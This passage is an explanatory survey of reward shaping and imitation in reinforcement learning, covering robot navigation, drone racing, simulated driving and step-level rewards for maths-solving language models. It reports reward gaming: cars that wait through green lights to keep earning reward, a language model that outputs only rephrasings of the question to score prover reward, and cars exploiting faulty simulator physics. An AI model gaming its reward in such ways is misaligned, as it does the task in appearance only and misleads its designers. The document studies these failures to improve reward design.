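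Sun and colleagues got experimental results that agree with the theory. They estimated the value from an expert's recorded attempts and trained agents on simulated control tasks, running each method 25 times. On the more complex tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop, agents that looked one step ahead learned very little. Agents needed a horizon of 20% to 30% of the episode to perform well. Shaping alone, with the full horizon, still beat the same algorithm without shaping.

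Cheng and colleagues shorten the horizon gradually. They use a heuristic h, which is a guess at the value of each state, and change both the reward and the discount factor:

reward: r + (1 − λ)γh(s′)
discount factor: λγ

The agent maximises its next reward plus the heuristic's estimate of all later rewards when λ is 0, and faces the original problem when λ is 1. The designer raises λ during training, so the agent relies on the heuristic early and on its own experience later. If the heuristic is exactly right, every choice of λ gives the correct policy.

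They tested this on five simulated robot tasks with 30 runs each. In one, a robot arm had to reach a target and received −1 per step until it did. The baseline algorithm struggled with or without shaping, while the version with the heuristic and the lower discount factor reached the best possible performance much sooner. The gains were small for a running robot, and a swimming robot may have settled on a worse way of moving. In the hopping task with a constant λ, performance fell once λ exceeded 0.98, which suggests that the shorter horizon caused the improvement.

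Potential-based shaping made the standard algorithm worse than no shaping at all, the opposite of what Sun and colleagues found. Cheng and colleagues point out that shaping changes the size of the rewards, to which their algorithm is very sensitive. Their potential for the arm task included the distance to the target multiplied by 100, while the ordinary reward was −1. They had also tuned the learning rate for the unshaped reward and kept it for the shaped one, which may have put shaping at a disadvantage. Still, shaping can hurt learning in practice because the theorem covers only which policy is best, not how a particular algorithm learns it.

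Cheng and colleagues also prove that learning goes better with a cautious heuristic, one that doesn't overstate what the agent can achieve, whereas *A\** needs an optimistic estimate of the remaining distance. The row-and-column distance, for example, is ideal for *A\** but creates the trap in room Z. A heuristic doesn't have to come from a good policy. In a chain of ten states, the values of a policy that moved at random worked well as a heuristic because they rose and fell in the same places as the true values.

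None of these errors need arise when the designer has a full map. Luo and Cai (2025), in *Bridging Deep Reinforcement Learning and Motion Planning for Model-Free Navigation*, cover a simulated building with a graph of reachable points and compute the distance to the goal from each one. Their agent receives a reward whenever it gets closer than it has been before in the episode. Going back and forth earns nothing because each record counts only once, even though this is not potential-based shaping. The agent has to know its closest distance so far, since the reward depends on it. In mazes with flying and driving robots, the trained policies succeeded in all of 200 trials, whereas policies trained with straight-line distance or with rewards for novelty never did. A reward built from a single planned path also gave full success until Luo and Cai blocked doors on that path. Success then fell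 to 0, while it stayed near 100% with the reward based on the whole graph.

### Why a perfect solver can give no signal

In the derivation above, every move had a cost. Suppose instead that the robot's only reward is 1 for reaching G, with no step cost, discounting or time limit. All the doors open both ways, so an optimal policy reaches the exit from every room, and every room has a value of 1. Moving from A to B or from A to W leaves the value unchanged, so the advantage of either move is 0, as it is for every other move. Shaping with these values does no harm, but it gives the robot no more guidance than the reward at the exit already did. The only moves that would have a different advantage are those the robot cannot undo, such as falling into a pit.

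Language models that learn to solve mathematical problems are often in this position, since they typically receive 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) studied how to reward the intermediate steps. They use a second policy, the *prover*, which tries to finish the solution from the point the learner has reached. The reward for a step is the change in the prover's chance of success, which is the advantage of the step under the prover's policy. A prover that always finds the answer will succeed just as often after a useful step as after one that merely restates the question, so both steps score 0. A prover that almost never succeeds is equally uninformative.

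The best prover is therefore somewhere in between. One way to build provers of different strengths is to let the learner write K solutions and keep the best. With perfect selection, this succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

where p is the learner's own chance. Suppose a good step leaves the learner with a 30% chance of success and a poor step leaves it with 10%, a gap of 20 percentage points. With K = 4 the chances are 76% and 34%, and the gap grows to 42 points. With K = 32 they are almost 100% and 97%, and the gap shrinks to 3 points.

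Setlur and colleagues found the same pattern in a search experiment, in which a program proposed several next steps and kept those with the best scores. For a 2-billion-parameter model from Google's Gemma family, provers with K = 4 worked better than those with K = 2 or K = 32. They also used models of different sizes as provers for each other. The largest learner, with 27 billion parameters, did better with the 9-billion-parameter prover than with the 27-billion-parameter one.

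Setlur and colleagues prove that the learner's guaranteed improvement is larger when the prover's scores differ more between the steps the learner might take, and smaller when the prover ranks those steps very differently from the learner's own chances of success. For example, a shortcut along a narrow ledge might raise an expert climber's chance of success but lower a beginner's. Rewarding the beginner for steps that raise the expert's chances would push the beginner onto the ledge too early.

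The training reward added the prover's score to the usual reward for a correct answer. Each step received credit only for the change it made in the prover's chance of success, not for later changes. This matters because the changes over a whole solution add up to the final outcome minus a constant, by the same cancellation as in the shaping theorem. Again, the one-step horizon makes the signal useful. The learner's own success rate would not have helped, since the standard training method already estimates it.

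Models trained with the signal were over 7 percentage points more accurate than models trained only on the final answer, and the smaller one reached the same accuracy about six times faster. This is partly because a good step in a failed solution gets credit, whereas a reward for the final answer penalizes every step of that solution equally. The prover with 2 billion parameters was the better choice even for a learner with 9 billion, although both learners soon surpassed it. There is less evidence on prover strength for training than for search, because the training experiments included only two provers.

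One failed attempt rewarded steps for a strong prover's chance of success after each step, rather than for the change in that chance. The models learned to produce only rephrasings of the question. A strong prover still succeeds when it starts from a rephrased question, so these steps earned almost the full reward.

### How a step cost restores the signal

The perfect solver becomes informative again as soon as delay costs something. Give the robot in the maze 1 for reaching the exit and charge it c for each move. The value of a room under the best policy is then 1 − c·d(s), and the advantage of a move is

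−c + c(d(s) − d(s′))

This is 0 for an optimal move, −c for bumping into a wall and −2c for stepping away, which is the same pattern as before on a smaller scale. The chance of success stops changing once the solver always succeeds, but the distance still differs from one room to the next. Discounting has a similar effect because it makes a later success worth less.

An exact oracle can work even when the cost c is very small. With c = 0.01, going west from A has an advantage of −0.02, and the robot receives that number without error. Estimates from repeated attempts are far less precise. If a language model succeeds in 90% of attempts and the designer estimates that rate from 16 attempts, the typical error is about 0.075, which is large enough to hide a difference of 0.02.

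*SHAPE* (Ai, Shan and colleagues, 2026) includes a penalty of this kind in the shaping term for mathematical reasoning. It splits a solution into segments and uses the model's measured success rate at each boundary as the potential. The discount factor for a segment falls from 1 towards 0.9 as the segment gets longer. If a long segment with a discount factor of 0.9 leaves the success rate unchanged at 0.8, its shaping reward is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.08. At an unchanged success rate of 0.1, the penalty is only 0.01. The model is therefore penalized little for long attempts when it is far from an answer, and more for padding when it is close to one.

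They trained three models and tested them on five sets of mathematical problems. Average accuracy was 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points higher than with training on the final answer alone, and solutions were 23% to 32% shorter. The length-dependent discount can't account for all of the shortening. An earlier method from 2025, Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning, also rewards progress but has no explicit penalty for length, and it shortened solutions by 14% to 24% in the same tests. It improved average accuracy for only one of the three models.

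Ai and colleagues deliberately give up the guarantee of Ng, Harada and Russell by using a discount that depends on length, because the original reward is the same for rambling and concise correct solutions. They prove a weaker guarantee that a correct solution of any length earns more in total than an incorrect one, so the model can't gain by giving a short wrong answer.

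## What goes wrong when an agent is penalised for leaving the planned route?

A planner's route can be a poor one if the planner's model of the world is wrong. On the open grid the model was correct, so the agent gained nothing by switching to another shortest route. In practice, the map may lack a parked trolley, another robot may cross the route after the planner has finished, or a drone may accelerate more slowly than the planner's equations predict. The agent then does better by leaving the route, but the penalty reduces its reward for doing so. Unlike with potential-based shaping, the agent never regains the lost reward, so if the penalty is large enough, the behaviour with the highest total reward is no longer the one that reaches the goal soonest.

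### Waiting for an obstacle instead of going round it

Liu and colleagues designed MAPPER for warehouses where many robots share the floor with moving obstacles, half of which do not react to the robots. *A\** computes a reference path for each robot from a map of the fixed obstacles, so the path does not account for moving ones. A robot receives 30 for reaching the goal, −5 for a collision, −0.1 for a move and −0.5 for waiting, which is penalised more to encourage exploration. The route penalty, multiplied by a weight λ, is added to these rewards.

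Suppose a robot can move up, down, left or right, λ is 1, and something has stopped on the next cell of its route.

```
a  b  c
S  X  T
```

The robot is in S, the obstacle is in X, and the route runs from S through X to T. Going straight on would take two moves. Going round through a, b and c takes four, and each of these three cells is at distance 1 from the route, so the detour's total penalty is 4 × 0.1 + 3 × 1 = 3.4. If the robot waits k steps for the obstacle to leave and then goes straight on, the total penalty is 0.5k + 0.2, which is 3.2 for six steps and 3.7 for seven. The robot therefore prefers to wait up to six steps rather than take a detour that adds only two moves. Without the penalty for leaving the route, the total would be 0.4 for the detour and 0.7 for waiting even one step, so the robot would go round at once.

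These numbers illustrate the mechanism but do not describe MAPPER's robots, which can also move diagonally and have a λ of only 0.3. A MAPPER robot passes the obstacle in two diagonal moves, with one cell off the route. This reduces its reward by 0.5, compared with 0.7 for waiting one step, so the penalty does no harm here.

The problem returns with wider obstacles, because the robot has to go further from the route and stay away from it for longer. If the blockage is three cells wide, the off-route distances add up to 4 instead of 1, and the shortest way round incurs a total penalty of 1.6. Waiting two steps and then going straight incurs a total penalty of 1.3, although the detour is one step quicker. A safe weight therefore depends on the size of the obstacles, which the designer may not know in advance.

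In MAPPER's own tests, robots reached their goals in at least 99.7% of cases in six settings with up to 150 robots. When something blocked the reference path, they moved out of the crowd and then headed for the goal, as one would expect with such a small penalty for leaving the path.

### A direct test of strict route-following

*Mobile Robot Path Planning in Dynamic Environments through Globally Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compares a strict route-following reward with a more permissive one, called G2RL. A robot has to cross a 100×100 grid with fixed and moving obstacles. A\* computes one shortest route at the start from the fixed obstacles alone, and the route never changes. The robot sees the 15×15 cells around it, including any part of the route that runs through them.

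The strict reward for a step is

0.01 if the robot's next cell is on the route
−0.01 − 0.03·D if it is not

where D is the distance to the nearest cell of the route. The G2RL reward is

−0.01 for a free cell off the route
−0.11 for a collision
−0.01 + 0.1·N for a cell on the route

Here N is the number of route cells the robot has covered or bypassed since it was last on the route. N is 1 for an ordinary step along it. Once the robot has received this reward, those cells no longer count as part of the route, so the robot is rewarded for each one only once.

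In the example with the blocked cell, a G2RL robot that goes round loses 0.01 in each of the three cells off the route and then receives 0.19 in T, for a total of 0.16. If it waits k steps and goes straight on, it receives 0.18 − 0.01k. Waiting therefore gives a higher reward only if the obstacle leaves after one step, and two steps of waiting give the same reward as the two-step detour. Under the strict reward, going round gives −0.11, while every step of waiting adds 0.01 because the robot is still on the route.

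| Reward | Going round | Waiting k steps, then straight on | Longest wait that beats going round |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPER's step costs, no route penalty | −0.4 | −0.2 − 0.5k | none |
| MAPPER's step costs, penalty weight 1 | −3.4 | −0.2 − 0.5k | 6 steps |
| Strict route-following | −0.11 | 0.02 + 0.01k | any length |
| G2RL | 0.16 | 0.18 − 0.01k | 1 step |

Wang and colleagues tested both rewards on three kinds of map, with start and goal 50, 100 or 150 cells apart. They ran 100 trips for each combination. A trip failed if it took more than twice the distance between start and goal, counted in rows and columns. The strict robots succeeded in 68% to 89% of trips, and the G2RL robots succeeded in all of them.

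The detour figures show the same pattern. They measure extra steps, including steps spent waiting, as a percentage of the shortest route around the fixed obstacles. The strict robots needed 28.9% to 39.5% more steps than that route, and the G2RL robots needed 6.5% to 16.7% more. These averages cover only successful trips, which leaves out the strict robots' slowest ones, so the real gap is probably wider. Even so, the strict robots did worse on every map and at every distance than a robot that learned nothing and reran *A\** whenever something got in its way. That robot needed 12.3% to 23.7% more steps than the shortest route.

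The two rewards differ in two ways, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the penalty. The strict reward penalises leaving the route more heavily, and it also rewards the robot for every step it spends on the route, even standing still. It has no separate reward for arriving, so a robot that walks a 50-cell route in 50 steps earns 0.50 before discounting, while one that takes 100 steps without leaving the route earns 1.00. Wang and colleagues observed extra waiting and suggest that the strict reward can cause deadlocks, but either difference could explain this. Testing a strict reward that counted each cell only once would have separated the two explanations.

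### Earning reward by staying put

Simulated cars have exploited a similar loophole. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, examined a popular reward for city driving from an earlier system called Roach. At every step, this reward compares the car's speed, position and heading with those that hand-written driving rules would choose. At a red light the rules call for a speed of zero, so a car that stands there keeps earning the full reward for speed. Lights in this simulator often stay red for a long time and green only briefly. Some policies learned to stay put through the green light and wait for the next red. In many training runs the cars eventually stopped doing this, but they still approached green lights more slowly than usual.

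Jaeger and colleagues replaced the reward with one based on *route completion*. At each step, the car's reward is the percentage of the route it has just covered. Minor violations such as speeding multiply that reward by a factor below 1, and a collision ends the episode. The total cannot exceed 100%, however long the car takes, so it gains nothing by waiting. The reward still needs a planned route, but only to measure progress.

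Which reward worked better depended on the number of samples used for each update of the network. The driving score runs from 0 to 100 and combines route completion with penalties for violations.

| Samples per update | Reward based on driving rules | Route completion |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 34 | 21 |
| 1,024 | 2 | 38 |

The detailed guidance helped with small updates. With large updates, the cars learned not to drive at all on many routes. A stationary car keeps a good position and heading, so it loses only the reward for speed. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that larger updates are less noisy, which makes a policy more likely to get stuck in such a poor solution. Large updates matter because they let many simulators collect data in parallel. With 300 million samples, a policy trained with the route-completion reward scored 64. A separate rule-based planner scored 73, but it had advance information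 about the hazards along the route.

### When the planner has the physics wrong

Unlike an obstacle on the route, an error in the planner's equations of motion isn't visible, and in drone racing a small error can cause a crash. The drone has to fly through a series of gates in a given order as fast as possible. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of controlling the drone.

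In *trajectory tracking*, a planner spends hours computing the fastest possible flight for a simplified model of the drone. During the flight, a controller keeps the drone as close as it can to the state that the plan prescribes for each moment. *Contouring control* also follows a planned path but chooses its own timing, trading progress along the path against distance from it. The third controller is a neural network that learned by reinforcement learning, without any planned path. Its reward at each step is

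‖g − p‖ − ‖g − p′‖ − 0.01·‖ω‖

where g is the centre of the next gate, p and p′ are the drone's positions before and after the step, and ω is its rate of rotation. This *gate progress* is a progress reward with a small penalty for turning fast. A crash costs 10 and finishing the race earns 10.

The headline results give the share of successful flights.

| | Planner's simplified model | More realistic simulation | Real drone |
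|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory tracking | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| Contouring control | 76% | 20% | 50% |
| Reinforcement learning on gate progress | 100% | 100% | 85% |

Tracking had the fastest average lap under the simplified model, at 4.92 seconds against 5.14 for the learned network, but it crashed the real drone immediately after launch. This table alone is not enough to blame the planned trajectory, because the controllers also differ in other ways. The first two solve an optimisation problem during the flight, while the third is a trained network. The network could also benefit from *domain randomisation*, in which the simulator varies quantities such as thrust and drag during training so that the network can cope with a range of drones.

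Song and colleagues therefore trained two networks with the same learning algorithm and without domain randomisation, rewarding one for tracking the planned trajectory and the other for gate progress. Both flew well under the simplified model. In the realistic simulation, the tracking network failed, while the gate-progress network passed every gate and kept its lap times low.

A companion test kept the tracking objective and changed the algorithm, comparing a classical controller with a trained network. The controller followed the trajectory more closely, but both completed the lap in about 4.9 seconds under the simplified model and both failed in the realistic simulation. The outcome therefore depended much more on the objective than on the algorithm. This result comes from one simulated track, but it is much better evidence against using a reference trajectory than the headline table.

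The tracking reward goes wrong because, unlike the gate-progress reward, it depends on the plan being feasible. Both rewards give feedback at every step, so that can't be the cause. A time-optimal trajectory always uses all the available thrust, leaving none for corrections. If the drone accelerates slightly less than the model predicts, it falls behind the planned position, which keeps moving on schedule. The drone then gets more reward for closing the gap than for staying clear of the next gate's frame, so it may cut the corner. The gate-progress network learned to assign low values to positions near the frame, and its drone flew closer to the centre of the gate, whereas the tracking network assigned high values to positions near the planned one, however risky they were.

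The rigid schedule may be a large part of the problem, since contouring control, which has no schedule, coped better with the realistic simulation and the real drone. But its path came from a different planner, so this is only weak evidence. A designer can also leave slack in the plan by assuming less thrust than the drone can deliver. Earlier researchers did this and tracked a trajectory on the real drone with 100% success, but their laps took 6.12 seconds, compared with 5.35 for the learned network.

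### Obstacles between the drone and the gate

Rewarding gate progress can also fail when a drone has to fly away from the next gate before it can reach it. Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) showed this in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* by adding obstacles that force such detours on two tracks. Without obstacles, drones trained on gate progress completed 100% and 98% of their three-lap runs. With obstacles, they didn't complete a single lap on either track. Drones trained with a sparse reward for passing gates and finishing laps completed 98% of their runs on the easier track despite the obstacles, but they also failed on the harder one.

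This happens because gate progress, like the row-and-column distance in the nine-room maze, ignores obstacles. A drone that backs away from an obstacle loses reward immediately and regains it only when it comes round the other side. The losses and gains nearly cancel over the whole manoeuvre, so a successful detour would still be worthwhile. But the drone has to find the detour first, and the reward makes every early attempt look like a mistake. Pasumarti and colleagues also say that the reward constrains exploration during training.

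Measuring the remaining distance around the obstacles would count the first move away from the gate as progress, but the designer would then need a correct map, at least during training. Pasumarti and colleagues mention a related remedy, planning a coarse path around the obstacles and tracking it, but object that it would fail if the obstacles moved. Their own method uses neither a path nor a progress reward. Two drones train against each other and receive 10 for passing a gate while in the lead, 5 for passing it otherwise, and 50 for finishing a lap in the lead. The resulting policy won 91% of its simulated races on average. On the real version of the easier track, it was the only policy to complete the course with obstacles.

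### Reasons to keep a reference path

The failures above mostly involve a wrong plan or a route that was only one of many good ones. A racetrack has fewer good routes, and a good plan contains information that an agent would take a long time to discover, such as where to brake.

Evans, Engelbrecht and Jordaan (2023), in *High-speed Autonomous Racing using Trajectory-aided Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained small simulated racing cars to drive from 20 laser distance readings, without a map. During training, a planner that did have the map computed a racing line with a speed for each point. At every step, a simple path-following program worked out how it would drive from the car's current position to follow that line. The car's reward was

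0.2 · (1 − |v − v\*| − |δ − δ\*|), but never less than 0

where v and δ are the car's speed and steering angle, and v\* and δ\* are the program's. Finishing a lap added 1 and a crash cost 1. This is a form of action matching in which the oracle chooses again from wherever the car is. A car that has left the racing line is not charged for its distance from it, and it gets the full reward if it steers back as the program would.

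With a top speed of 6 metres per second, these cars completed over 75% of their laps on each of four tracks. Cars with a baseline reward completed fewer than 25% on three of the four, though they were slightly faster when they did finish. On the one track where Evans and colleagues tested the whole range of speeds, the baseline cars completed no laps at 8 metres per second, while the others completed 40%.

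However, the baseline also used a reference path. It rewarded speed along the track and subtracted a penalty for the car's distance from the centre line, a route no racing driver would choose. The experiment therefore compares a good reference path with a poor one and does not show how a car would do with none.

It also shows a reference protecting the agent from errors in the simulator. The baseline cars drove at nearly full speed everywhere and slid through the corners, often travelling more than 15 degrees, and sometimes more than 30, away from where they were pointing. The simulator is accurate only up to about 8 degrees, so these cars had learned to exploit physics that a real car wouldn't obey. The cars that learned from the planner slowed down for corners as it did and slid by 10 degrees at most. In the drone experiments, by contrast, the plan itself depended on the faulty physics.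 Evans and colleagues expect the planner-trained agents to transfer better to real cars, but tested them only in simulation.

Reference paths also help on long trips. When Liu and colleagues removed the planner's guidance from MAPPER, the success rate fell from nearly 100% to between 21% and 88%, and was lowest on the largest map. This does not show that the route penalty helps, because the guidance also gave the robots intermediate targets along the path. Liu and colleagues attribute the benefit to these targets, which divide one long trip into many short ones.

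Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, use a route penalty to make a robot predictable to the people around it, so that it leaves the planned path only when it has to. It often has to, because their *A\** path deliberately ignores temporary obstacles. They first train the robot with rewards for reaching the goal and for progress along the path. Once its performance levels off, they gradually add terms for staying near the path, keeping to a reference speed and moving smoothly. The average success rate was 65.8%, compared with 52.4% when all the terms were present from the start. Because the three terms were added together, the route penalty's share of the gain is unknown, but the result fits the idea that behavioural penalties do most harm while the agent is still exploring.

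If all of these terms are negative, an agent that has not yet learned to reach the goal can reduce its total penalty by crashing immediately. Freitag and colleagues therefore scaled each term to run from −1 to 1. However, an agent with positive terms can collect more reward by arriving later, and one of their algorithms tended towards slightly longer episodes.

Another option is to make the penalty tiny. *From Seeing to Experiencing*, a 2025 paper on training navigation models, does this.

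*From Seeing to Experiencing* gives a robot 2,000 for reaching the goal and deducts 200 for a collision, but only 0.00005 for each unit of deviation from the reference trajectory. A robot that stayed ten units from that trajectory for a thousand steps would lose 0.5. A penalty this small can decide between nearly equal routes, but it can't make waiting behind an obstacle worthwhile.

Path-following can also be a separate job within a larger system. *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a policy whose only task is to follow a given path. Its target is always the point one metre further along the path, and it receives a penalty of 1 for each step, so it learns to reach the target quickly. Staying close to the path is then part of the goal, and the quality of the path depends on the planner that supplies it.

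### Showing the agent the route without rewarding it

*Path-conditioned Reinforcement Learning-based Local Planning for Long-Range Navigation* trains a robot that sees the planned path but gets no reward for staying near it. The robot has a depth camera and receives the path as 15 waypoints. Its main reward is for being close to the goal near the end of the episode. It also gets a bonus for shortcuts that grows with the length of path skipped, as G2RL's reward for rejoining the route does.

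The robot trained on a mixture of good and bad paths. Some came from *A\**, and others from a search that a randomly placed point pulled off course, adding detours. The training program then shifted each waypoint by up to a metre, which sometimes put the path through an obstacle.

In unfamiliar simulated terrain, a robot with no path reached the goal in 83% of episodes, with an SPL of 0.75. The new policy did better when given an optimal path, with 87% success and an SPL of 0.82. When given a badly degraded path, at least a quarter longer than necessary and with waypoints up to two metres out of place, it did almost the same as the robot with no path, with 83% success and an SPL of 0.74.

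The paper also reports on versions trained without some of these ingredients, all tested on degraded paths. The table gives their success rates for the nearest and most distant goals.

| Training | Goal up to 10 m away | Goal 60–70 m away |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal paths only, no bonus | 63% | 5% |
| Paths with detours, no bonus | 54% | 28% |
| Paths with detours, shortcut bonus | 29% | 18% |
| Paths with detours and shifted waypoints, no bonus | 92% | 54% |
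| Paths with detours and shifted waypoints, shortcut bonus | 89% | 70% |

The version trained only on optimal paths learned to follow the path rigidly, even though it was never rewarded for doing so. The path was always right during training, so following it was the best way to reach the goal. Removing the route penalty is therefore not enough to make an agent independent of its planner, because the agent also needs to encounter wrong plans during training.

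Shifting the waypoints during training made the largest difference. The shortcut bonus clearly helped only on the longest trips, and it was associated with lower success when the waypoints weren't shifted.

The path could still convey preferences that the reward left out. In a test in a university building, the experimenters chose a path that avoided stairs. Other routes of similar length had more stairs, which were riskier for the four-legged robot. The robot kept to the safer route for about 90 metres.

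The policy has no explicit way to tell a good plan from a bad one when it sets out. How much it relies on a path depends on how reliable the paths were in training, and the designer can't easily adjust this afterwards. The paper suggests that the planner could supply an estimate of the path's reliability, or the robot could form one from its recent experience.

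## What happens when the oracle sees more than the agent?

A planned route can be correct and as short as possible but still be a bad example for a robot that has to search for the goal. The planner usually knows where the goal is, so it doesn't need the moves that a good search includes, such as looking into a side room or reading a sign.

### Two doors and a sign

```
door — · — · — S — · — · — door
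               |
              sign
```

An agent starts at S, three steps from each of two doors. The goal is equally likely to be behind either door, and opening the wrong one ends the episode. A sign shows which door is right, but reading it takes two extra steps, one there and one back. The agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for every step.

The oracle knows which door is right, so it walks straight to the goal without reading the sign and earns 10 − 3 = 7. An agent that learns to copy these walks also goes straight to a door, but it can't know which one is right, so it succeeds half the time and averages 5 − 3 = 2. An agent that reads the sign always succeeds and earns 10 − 5 = 5.

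The copy therefore earns five points less than the oracle. It loses two of those points because it does not know where the goal is, and no training could recover them. It loses the other three because it copied a teacher that did not need the sign. In *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) use the term *imitation gap* for the mismatch between such a teacher's policy and the policy its student learns.

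### Why the copy guesses

Weihs and colleagues prove that a student trained with the usual imitation loss learns the average of the teacher's choices, taken over all the situations that look the same to the student. This is *policy averaging*. At S, the two situations look identical. If the student goes left with probability q and right otherwise, its average loss is

−½ log q − ½ log(1 − q)

which is smallest at q = ½. Any probability it gave to the sign would have to come out of the other two moves, which would raise the loss. More demonstrations don't help, because the oracle goes left in half of them, right in the other half, and to the sign in none.

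In this example, the student does worse when it chooses its own actions in training and the oracle corrects them. Suppose the student has taken one step to the left. In the original demonstrations, the oracle was there only when the goal was on the left, so the student learned to keep going. Now the oracle's corrections are to continue in half of the cases and to turn back in the other half. The student learns to move at random until it reaches a door, which takes nine steps on average, and its average return falls from 2 to −4.

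Weihs and colleagues describe the same aimless walk in a corridor with the goal at one end. The agent starts in the middle and sees only a short way ahead. It should pick a direction, walk until it can see that end, and turn round if the goal isn't there. With ten cells on each side and a view of one cell, this strategy takes 19 steps on average to reach the goal. An agent trained to copy an oracle that knows where the goal is wanders at random until it sees either end, and takes 91 steps on average.

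Experiments on a two-dimensional version of this task varied how far the teacher and the student could see. Students came close to the best possible result when the teacher's view matched theirs. They did much worse when the teacher could see even slightly farther, although the largest differences in view did not always produce the worst students.

### Following the oracle only where the agent can

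Adaptive insubordination, the method that Weihs and colleagues propose, uses imitation in some states and reinforcement learning in others. The training loss in state s is

w(s) · (imitation loss) + (1 − w(s)) · (reinforcement learning loss)

To set the weight w(s), they add a second output to the student's network, which does nothing except imitate the teacher. If this auxiliary policy predicts the teacher's move well, the student evidently has the information it needs to copy that move. The weight is

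w(s) = exp(−α · D(s))

where D(s) measures how far the auxiliary policy is from the teacher's policy (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions) and α controls how quickly the weight falls.

At S, the auxiliary policy gives each door a probability of ½, so D is log 2, or 0.69. With α = 5, the weight is 0.03, and the student learns almost entirely from the reward. Once the student has read the sign, the auxiliary policy can predict the oracle's moves exactly, so D falls to 0, the weight rises to 1, and the student copies the oracle from there. The student still has to discover by trial and error that the sign is worth reading, but the oracle teaches it what to do afterwards.

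Weihs and colleagues compared 15 training methods on 13 tasks, some of which they designed to have an imitation gap. In one of these, Poisoned Doors, one door gives a reward of 1 but needs a long code that the agent can only learn by trial and error. The other doors open freely. One of them, different in each episode, gives 2, and the rest give −2. The teacher always knows which door gives 2, so it never enters the code, but a student who doesn't know this does best by learning the code. In two other, more standard tasks, a robot had to reach given coordinates in a building or find an object of a given kind.

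| Training | Poisoned Doors, average reward | Reaching coordinates, success | Finding an object, success after 10% of training | Finding an object, success after full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 0 | 79.0% | 11.1% | 31.6% |
| Imitation alone | −0.59 | 76.7% | 8.8% | 13.6% |
| Both, without adaptive weights | −0.17 | 78.2% | 11.7% | 19.8% |
| Adaptive insubordination | 1 | 88.2% | 22.7% | 29.9% |

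Only the adaptive method learned the code. Imitating first and then switching to reinforcement learning failed too, because the student had to unlearn the habit of opening the free doors and then find the code by chance. The gap between what the oracle and the agent see should matter more when searching for objects than when navigating to known coordinates. In the object search, the adaptive method was about twice as good as the others early in training. By the end, reinforcement learning alone had a slightly higher success rate, so the oracle's advice mainly sped up learning.

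The weight can also be high where the student shouldn't copy the oracle, because the method detects only moves that the student can't predict. Suppose a two-step corridor leads from S to the fork between the doors, and the sign is still beside S. The oracle's first moves are then always the same. The auxiliary policy predicts them perfectly, so the weight is high, and the student copies them and walks past the sign. At the fork the weight drops, but going back to read the sign would now lose six points and save only five.

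### Doing without a reward, or changing the teacher

Adaptive insubordination needs a reward that the agent can learn from where imitation fails. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) considers a designer who has demonstrations but no reward. In its version of the two-door problem, opening one door reveals gold, for a reward of 10, and opening the other reveals a tiger, for a reward of −100. Listening at the doors gives a reward of −1 and, in the simplest case, always reveals where the tiger is. Ignoring discounting, an agent that copies an expert who already knows where the tiger is averages −45, while an agent that listens first gets 9.

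Their method first infers, from the demonstrations, which rewards the expert might be pursuing. The demonstrations don't determine the value of listening, because the expert never listens, and some methods of inferring rewards would penalise anything the expert never did. The designer therefore adds an estimate of how much exploration reduces the reward. The agent then trains in a simulator to maximise its expected reward, given its uncertainty about both the rewards and the hidden facts.

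The estimate can be quite rough. In the example with the doors and the sign, reading the sign is worthwhile if it loses the agent fewer than five points. In their experiments, agents explored when there was an imitation gap and otherwise behaved like the expert. A designer who already knows the reward, as is usual when the oracle is a path planner, has less need for this method.

Other researchers change the teacher instead. *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) trains a teacher by reinforcement learning but hides from it whatever the student can't infer from its own observations. Such a teacher would have to learn to read the sign, and the student could then copy it. *RAIL* (2026) follows a similar idea. Its students and teachers both got perfect scores in two of three test tasks, and in the third the students came within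 0.01 of their teachers. The paper also tested letting the student act while the fully informed teacher corrected it. This helped with the student's own errors but didn't resolve the difference in information.

Both methods need a teacher that can be trained, which a shortest-path program can't be, so its designer has to change the information it uses to plan.

The gap also appears outside robotics. *Look Before You LEAP* (2026) studies a student model that answers questions about images. Its teacher is a frozen copy that receives a crop of the relevant part of the image. The student already has every pixel in the crop, but the crop makes details easier to resolve. To answer well on its own, the student has to recognize that it needs a closer look, choose where to look, and interpret what it finds. The teacher gives guidance only on interpretation, because it receives a crop that has already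 been chosen. Imitating the teacher made the student use its image tools less often.

### Hidden information in a shaping reward

An oracle's knowledge does less harm in a shaping reward than in a demonstration. Suppose the potential of a state is the oracle's value for it, 10 − d(s), and is 0 once the episode has ended. The agent can't see this number because it depends on which door is right. The shaped rewards for each step are as follows.

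| What the agent does | Shaped rewards | Shaped total | Original total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the right door | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Goes straight to the wrong door | −2, −2, −6 | −10 | −3 |
| Reads the sign first | −2, 0, 0, 0, 0 | −2 | 5 |

Every total falls by 7, the potential at the start. Guessing now averages −5 and reading the sign gets −2, so reading the sign is still three points better. The potentials along the way cancel whether or not the agent can see them. If the doors were at different distances, the amount subtracted would vary from episode to episode, but the agent couldn't influence it, so the ranking of policies would stay the same.

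But the policy must not see the reward. Some agents with memory receive their last reward as an input. Such an agent could step left, check whether it got 0 or −2, and work out which door is right without reading the sign. It would then fail once the shaping reward was switched off.

Action matching doesn't preserve the ranking. Suppose the designer compares the agent's first three moves with the oracle's and gives a point for each match. Guessing matches all three or none, for an average of 1.5 points. An agent that reads the sign spends its first two moves on the detour and gets 1 point. If the designer adds these points to the original reward with a weight λ, guessing earns 2 + 1.5λ and reading the sign earns 5 + λ, so guessing earns more once λ exceeds 6.

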